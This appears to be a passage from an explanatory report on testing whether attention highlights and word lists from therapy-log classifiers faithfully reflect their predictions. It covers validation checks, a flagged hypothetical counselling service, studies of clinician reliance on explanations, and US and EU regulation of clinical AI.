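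The plain attention weights improved much less, from 0.44 to 0.39 and from 0.60 to 0.52. They became worse at finding the single most important word. Removing the word with the highest weight changed 7.3% of labels instead of 8.4% with the first formula, and 4.3% instead of 5.4% with the second. This makes sense because the network now multiplies each hidden state by a_i s_i, so displaying a_i alone leaves out s_i. A clinic that adopted this design but kept its old heat maps of a_i would gain very little.

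### When a linear model is the better choice

A logistic regression on word counts avoids most of these problems. Its score for a class is a constant plus the sum of each word's count times its coefficient, so removing one occurrence of a word lowers the score by exactly that word's coefficient. This makes the coefficient a faithful explanation by construction. Its sign shows whether the word raises or lowers the score, and its value doesn't depend on the other words in the text.

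A linear model loses some accuracy compared with a neural network, but the loss may be small. *Predicting which patients with cancer will see a psychiatrist or counsellor* (Nunez, Leung and colleagues, 2024) used the first oncology consultation notes of 47,625 patients. For seeing a counsellor, the AUROC was 0.764 with a linear model on word counts and 0.784 with the best neural network. For seeing a psychiatrist, it was 0.784 with the linear model and 0.824 with the best neural network. BERT did worse than the linear model on both, possibly because most of the notes were too long for it.

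The ten most important tokens for predicting whether a patient would see a counsellor, judged by their coefficients, also included a surname and the tokens "princ" and "georg", which point to the city of Prince George. Nunez and colleagues note that such local features could make the models less accurate elsewhere. In a linear model, a developer can find these features by reading the list of coefficients and then remove them from the input.

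A linear model is therefore the better choice when its accuracy is close to the network's, or when the word list is the main purpose of the work. Both were arguably true of the negative column in the therapy-log study. Logistic regression did almost as well as the network on negative logs, so it could have given the researchers exact, signed word scores with little loss of accuracy. The network's advantage was mainly on the smaller classes.

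Coefficients still need careful reading because the model splits weight between words that tend to occur together, such as "worried" and "anxious", and the split can change with the data. A model of single words also gives "worried" the same coefficient whether or not "not" comes before it, so it needs word pairs as extra features, like the "not anxious" in Shickel and colleagues' 2016 regression. When the meaning depends on longer stretches of text, as in "I used to worry about every exam", word pairs won't be enough, and a neural network tested by deleting words is probably better.

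## Checks needed before word-level evidence is used in care

A deletion test shows which words a classifier depends on in the texts tested. A therapist also needs to know whether the labels have any clinical meaning, and whether the same words would affect its predictions for clients who write differently. Checking the labels first makes sense, because a word list from a classifier with unreliable labels isn't worth testing for faithfulness.

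A hypothetical counselling service has 6,000 logs from 600 clients and has trained a recurrent network with an attention layer to label logs as negative or not. The words "worry", "anxiety" and "not" have the highest summed attention. Its results are invented, and its thresholds are only examples, since researchers have not agreed on any. The service should still set the thresholds before it sees the results. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) similarly registered their trained models and hypotheses before testing them on new people.

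### Labels and a clinical measure

Several people should independently label the same few hundred logs, and the clients who wrote them should fill in a symptom questionnaire in the same week. If the labellers often disagree, or if clients with more negative logs don't report more symptoms, the service should not proceed. In the 2017 therapy-log study, agreement was only moderate, and the researchers did not compare the labels with a clinical measure.

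Faust and colleagues' May 2026 study of 751 therapy sessions gives an idea of how strongly the valence of clients' speech can be expected to correlate with questionnaire scores. They used the OQ-45, a 45-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 180, on which a total of 64 or more indicates clinically significant distress. The clients saw 11 therapists at one online clinic in California, and nine of the therapists were students with no previous clinical experience. The average valence of a client's speech correlated with the total at −0.31 and with the symptom items at −0.34. For the items on relationships and social roles, the correlations were about −0.2.

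With a correlation of −0.31, the valence score accounts for about 10% of the variation in distress. Using it to guess a client's OQ-45 total would reduce the typical error by only about 5%.

Faust and colleagues also used the therapists' words as a control for topic. A therapist who discusses a client's bereavement will use unpleasant words too, and the therapists' valence correlated with the clients' at 0.50. But the therapists' valence had almost no correlation with the questionnaire (−0.02), so the topic of conversation probably doesn't explain the main result.

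Most clients contributed several sessions, so the correlation mixes differences between clients with changes within each client over time. Faust and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the 91 sessions from clients who had five or fewer sessions, and got −0.32. With so few sessions, the margin of error is roughly ±0.2. The clinic requires therapists to read the questionnaire results before each session, so some of the conversation may have been about those results.

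The OQ-45 also sorts clients into four alert categories, from normal functioning to a risk of dropout or a bad outcome. Valence differed significantly between the categories, but category explained only about 5% of the variation in valence. With one of the two scoring methods, the second most serious category had the lowest average valence. The alerts come from the questionnaire, so these differences don't show that language can predict deterioration before the questionnaire does.

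A more specific measure would be better for a list about worry. Gu and colleagues had 963 people in the US and UK describe their worry and depression in words, phrases and paragraphs, and trained models to predict their scores on four questionnaires. For 145 new people recruited 41 months later, the predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.60 to 0.79. These correlations are much higher than in the session study, presumably because people were asked directly about worry and depression.

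Worry is hard to separate from general distress. In the first sample, scores on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire correlated at 0.82 and 0.85 with two depression questionnaires, but at only 0.76 with a questionnaire about worry. The service should therefore also use a depression questionnaire and check that its labels aren't just as closely related to the depression scores.

In the hypothetical service, two labellers agree well on which logs are negative (kappa 0.74). Clients with more negative logs tend to have higher GAD-7 scores (correlation 0.35), but the correlation is only 0.05 for the same client over time. The list may still help describe groups of clients, but it is unsuitable for following one client's progress.

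### Random seeds and data splits

Next, the service should train the network repeatedly from different random starting points and on different parts of the data, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments showed that a single run isn't enough. Ten starting points and five splits give 50 lists of words ranked by attention. A word fails if it drops out of the top ten in more than, say, five of them.

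All of a client's logs must stay on the same side of each split, because otherwise the network can do well by recognising that client's habits. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, measured the effect of such leakage using a logistic regression that classified 286,994 Reddit posts, half from anxiety forums and half from general ones. F1 was 0.893 when each author's posts stayed on one side of the split and about 0.90 when posts were split at random, so leakage added less than one percentage point.

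That is reassuring for Reddit, but probably not for therapy logs. People in the anxiety forums wrote only about 1.7 posts each, while a client who writes ten logs gives a network much more chance to learn their habits. It is also unclear how well Utsa separated the general posts by author, because those posts had no consistent user identifiers. For another test, which used each person's first few posts, Utsa had to create artificial control users by grouping posts chronologically.

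Accuracy is also less stable when the training sample is small. When Gu and colleagues trained on 100 people, accuracy, measured as a correlation, differed by up to 0.24 from the value they reached with the full sample. The difference was at most 0.09 with 300 people and 0.03 with 700. Word lists are probably less stable than accuracy, since a word's rank can depend on a few occurrences.

In the hypothetical service, "worry" is in the top ten in all 50 runs and "not" in 48, but "anxiety" is in only 31 because its rank depends on seven clients who wrote about "my anxiety" in nearly every log. Whenever most of them are in the training portion, the word drops out of the top ten for the test portion. The service should therefore leave "anxiety" out of any general claim until it has logs from more clients.

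### Shuffled labels and equally common words

A network trained on shuffled labels can't learn anything general about valence from them. If a word still gets a high weight, the cause must be something else, such as its frequency, its position or the network's earlier training. The service should repeat the training with many shufflings and compare each word's mean relative weight (its weight divided by the uniform share) in the real run with the range from the shuffled runs. Any pretraining must be the same in both. Otherwise a network that had already learned about happy and sad tweets, as in the 2017 study, could seem to have learned from the therapy logs.

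With 99 shufflings, a real value above all the others has a p-value of 0.01. Shuffling labels only among each client's own logs makes the test stricter, because the network can then still learn which clients tend to write negative logs. The service should also compare each word with others that are about equally common. Here are its results:

| Word | Relative weight, real labels | Range with shuffled labels | Mean for equally common words |
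|---|---|---|---|
| worry | 4.8 | 0.9–1.9 | 1.3 |
| anxiety | 3.9 | 0.8–2.2 | 1.2 |
| not | 1.9 | 0.8–1.5 | 1.1 |

All three words pass. People use "not" so often that it would be near the top of a list of summed weights even with shuffled labels, but its relative weight shows that the real labels made a difference. This comparison can fail, as it did in the earlier study of LIWC word categories, where the real category values had no significant advantage over substitutes.

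A related check is whether the classifier relies on obvious keywords. In Utsa's data, 71.9% of the anxiety posts contained a term such as "anxiety", "panic" or the name of a medication, compared with 0.7% of the general posts. Replacing these terms with a neutral marker lowered F1 only from 0.893 to 0.887. Utsa concludes that the model had learned deeper patterns rather than keywords.

But the model's input was 13 numbers per post, measuring features such as sentiment, first-person pronouns, length and punctuation, rather than the words themselves. Keywords could affect it only indirectly, mainly through the sentiment scores, so masking them was unlikely to make much difference. A network that takes every word as input could depend on keywords far more.

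Two pronoun measures alone gave an F1 of 0.870, which Utsa sees as evidence of self-focused attention in anxious people. But the choice of forums could also explain this result, because people on anxiety forums tend to write about themselves, while a general forum such as AskReddit consists largely of questions to other people. A fairer comparison would use personal stories from forums unrelated to mental health.

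Other researchers have removed the obvious clues from the data. *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior* (2023) used a Reddit dataset of people who had mentioned receiving a professional diagnosis. The dataset's creators had removed these people's posts in mental-health forums and any posts containing mental-health terms. In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers*, Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict diagnosis codes from Norwegian hospital notes, after deleting from each note any code that matched its label.

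Whether a therapy-log classifier should pass such a test depends on what the service claims it detects. A classifier of expressed worry should respond to the word "worried". If the service claims the classifier can detect anxiety in clients who don't mention it, the classifier has to work without that word.

### Deletion tests on the logs themselves

The service then has to show, with its own logs rather than film reviews, that the words influence the predictions. Many developers skip this step. Ngo and colleagues preferred attention to LIME and SHAP partly because they regarded it as "a direct window into the model's decision-making process". The experiments that replaced attention weights or deleted words give little support for that view.

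The service runs a deletion test on each listed word and on other equally common words. A listed word fails if removing it has no more effect than removing one of the others, or if the effect has no consistent direction. Words with similar meanings should also be removed together, since leaving one in can hide the effect of removing the other.

Removing "worry" lowers the probability of "negative" by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.01 for equally common words. In logs that contain both "worry" and "anxiety", removing both lowers it by 0.30. "Worry" therefore passes, although the effect of removing it alone looked small. Removing "not" changes the probability by only 0.01 on average, but the change in individual logs ranges from −0.45 to +0.40. The classifier clearly uses "not", but the word raises the probability of "negative" in some logs and lowers it in others, so it doesn't belong on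 a list of signs of distress.

An average also gives little information about the display for one log. The service should check how often the word with the largest attention weight is also the word whose removal lowers the probability most. The two match in 52% of logs here, so a therapist who treats the highlighted word as the main reason for the label would be wrong about half the time.

### Minimal pairs for negation, tense and person

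Deleting words can't show whether the classifier distinguishes who is worried, or when. The service needs minimal pairs for this, which are two texts that differ only in that one detail, and preferably at least a hundred pairs for each kind of change. Several people, ideally including former clients, should rate both texts in each pair without seeing the classifier's output. The developer's expectation isn't enough, because "My sister worries about me" could be a complaint or a comfort.

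The classifier fails if people see a clear difference and it often misses the difference or gets the direction wrong. These pairs are typical of the hypothetical results:

| Change | First text and probability of "negative" | Second text and probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Negated worry | I am worried about the exam: 0.93 | I am not worried about the exam: 0.71 |
| Negated neutral fact | The exam is on Monday: 0.22 | The exam is not on Monday: 0.49 |
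| Tense | I worry about every exam: 0.94 | I used to worry about every exam: 0.92 |
| Person | I worry about my sister: 0.90 | My sister worries about me: 0.89 |

Negating "worried" changes the classifier's output, but not enough to change the label. The classifier also treats "not" as mildly negative when nothing unpleasant is involved, much as Plisiecki's network did with "not tall". Tense and person make almost no difference, so a high weight on "worry" shows only that the log is about worry.

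Real logs contain constructions that are less obvious than these. The remark about "less overwhelm" that the sentiment model in the session study scored as negative would be a good basis for further pairs, as would phrases with "hardly", "no longer" and "stopped".

### New clients, sites, dialects and languages

The service has tested its classifier only on its own clients. It should freeze the classifier and run it on logs from people who joined later, and then on all the logs from at least one other site. A large drop in accuracy or a very different word list would be a failure. Gu and colleagues' test on people recruited years later is a good example of the first check, although both samples came from the same online recruitment platform.

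A classifier trained on data from many sites still needs to be tested on data from a new site. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier of psychosis risk on 943 interviews with 581 people at 24 sites in several countries. They kept each participant's interviews together when they split the data, which prevents one kind of leakage. But they did not hold out whole sites, so the test interviews could come from clinics that had also supplied training data.

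Utsa compared Reddit posts with 35 recorded interviews. The abstract describes the interviewees as having diagnosed anxiety disorders, but the study grouped them by a depression questionnaire, with 17 above the threshold and 18 below. Utsa did not report how well the classifier worked on the interviews. Instead, the study compared the direction of 12 features in the two datasets, and nine matched. If each direction were decided by a coin toss, nine or more would match about 7% of the time. Only three features differed significantly between the groups in both datasets. All three were measures of sentiment, and they did not include the pronoun rate, which was the strongest predictor on Reddit.

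Each dialect needs its own pairs and accuracy figures. In some varieties of English, "I ain't worried about nothing" means that the speaker isn't worried, but a classifier that treats two negations as cancelling out would interpret it as meaning the speaker is worried. Faust and colleagues warn that transcription and sentiment models may be less accurate for people who speak a non-standard dialect or English as an additional language. Translating the word list isn't enough for other languages. Turkish usually expresses "not" as part of the verb, so a Turkish list might have no separate entry for it.

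The second site in the hypothetical case gives clients a blank page instead of a form. F1 for negative logs falls from 0.86 to 0.74, and "worry" drops from first place to seventeenth. The service had partly measured the vocabulary of its own forms, and form vocabulary probably also influenced the 2017 list.

### What clinicians do with highlighted words

Even a faithful highlight can be useless or harmful if clinicians misread it. CHiRPE, published in January 2026, is an attempt to design explanations with clinicians. The program divides an interview into 15 symptom domains, and a language model rewrites each part as a third-person summary. A BERT classifier then labels each summary, and a majority vote gives the label for the whole interview. Accuracy was about 91%, but 83.6% of the interviews were from people at risk, so always answering "at risk" would have been about 84% accurate.

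Fong and colleagues computed SHAP scores for the words and presented them in several ways. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Text with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptom domains | 3.71 |
| Short narrative | 4.08 |
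| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with a narrative | 4.32 |

The two word-level formats did worst, which counts against attention displays because they usually look like the second row. But the ratings measure preference and plausibility, and the experts made no decisions with the explanations. A second language model wrote the narratives, so a narrative could read well without reflecting how the classifier reached its prediction. The SHAP scores also describe words in the generated summaries, not the patient's own words.

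In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews with help from a program about as accurate as they were. The program's help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations that highlighted words did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the program's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The participants were not clinicians, but the task closely resembles reading a highlighted therapy log.

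Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues ran a psychiatric version the same year, in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients and compared the choices with those of experts. Recommendations from a program did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse than they did on their own.

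*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed cases of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73.0% without help. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw an ordinary program's predictions, and by 4.4 points when heat maps on the X-rays accompanied those predictions. With a deliberately biased program, accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two declines wasn't significant, so the heat maps gave little protection against bad predictions.

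In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that a heat map shows where the important information is, but not how the program used it. Viewers usually assume that the program used it as a good clinician would. The paper concluded that current methods can't justify an individual prediction to a doctor or patient, and that thorough validation on different populations is a better basis for trust. Ghassemi and colleagues still thought explanations could help developers find faults.

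Sandeep Reddy replied in the same journal in 2022, defending explainability as important for trust in medical AI. In 2019, Cynthia Rudin had proposed replacing opaque models with ones that people can follow directly, and the case for logistic regression in therapy logs is similar. This solves the problem of faithfulness but may not solve that of reliance. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the workings of a simple model were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

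The objection by Ghassemi and colleagues seems strong for attention highlights on single logs, because the display highlights a word such as "worry" and leaves the therapist to supply the explanation. Increased trust is a weak argument for highlights if they also increase trust in wrong labels. Before using them, the service should give therapists a mixture of correctly and incorrectly labelled logs, with and without highlights, and count how often they accept a wrong label. If therapists accept more wrong labels with highlights, the service should not use them, even if therapists like them.

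### Research, quality review and decisions about one client

Researchers who compare thousands of logs can tolerate many errors, provided the errors are similar in the groups they compare. The hypothetical service could report that "worry" is typical of negative logs written on its forms. It should leave out "anxiety" for now and replace "not" with whole phrases tested in the same way, such as "not interesting". To make claims about how the classifier works, and not just about clients' vocabulary, it needs the deletion results.

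In a quality review, a manager might ask whether logs become less negative after a change to the programme. No client's treatment depends on a single label, but the result may affect funding and staffing. Systematic errors don't average out, so a site that asks about worries on its form will look worse than one that uses a blank page, even if their clients feel the same. The share of negative logs is probably more useful than a word list, and someone should read a random sample from each site to check whether an apparent change is real.

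To inform a decision about one client, the classifier would also have to follow changes in the same person, handle negation and tense, and work for people who write like that client. There should be evidence that therapists make better decisions with it than without it. The hypothetical classifier meets almost none of these requirements. When logs are short, a therapist can instead read the whole text in less than a minute.

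### Rules in late 2026

The rules also depend on the use. In the US, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January. It is non-binding, but it describes what the agency intends to regulate.

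Software has to meet four criteria to be exempt. The most relevant one for word highlights is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends describing the algorithm, the data behind it and the validation results in plain language, and including relevant patient information. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

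One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which counts as a device partly because the clinician can't see which key variables influenced the suggestions. An attention display can appear to fill this gap even when its weights are unfaithful and it shows the clinician the wrong variables. For this criterion, the guidance mentions usability testing but no test of faithfulness, so a developer could meet the wording with a display that people find clear, even if it is unfaithful.

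Two possible uses for therapy logs would fall outside the exemption in any case. Software that makes recommendations to patients instead of professionals counts as a device, although under separate policies the FDA doesn't enforce every requirement. An urgent suicide alert would probably count as one too, because the agency doesn't think clinicians have time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation.

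The main requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

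Most medical software that uses AI will be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because European device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, could escape this classification. Device makers had asked for an exemption from the Act's high-risk rules, but the final regulation moved only machinery out of the relevant list. The European Commission has also proposed a revision of device law that would limit the Act's role for medical devices. The Act's separate category of emotion recognition covers systems that use biometric data, so a classifier of typed text shouldn't fall under it.

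Once the rules apply, the EU AI Act's *Article 14* will require that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Its fourth paragraph, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 13* describes a further requirement, that a system be transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. A misleading highlight would seem to make both articles' requirements harder to meet. However, a system already on the market before the rules apply will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

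For research, the main reference is TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item reporting checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 to replace the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. It applies to studies that develop or test clinical prediction models, whether the models use regression or machine learning. Authors should report how they defined and assessed the outcome, how they divided the data, and how performance varied between groups of patients and between clusters such as hospitals. Following the checklist makes some faults easier to find, such as a split that puts one client's logs in both the training and test data, but it doesn't make a model good or its word list faithful.
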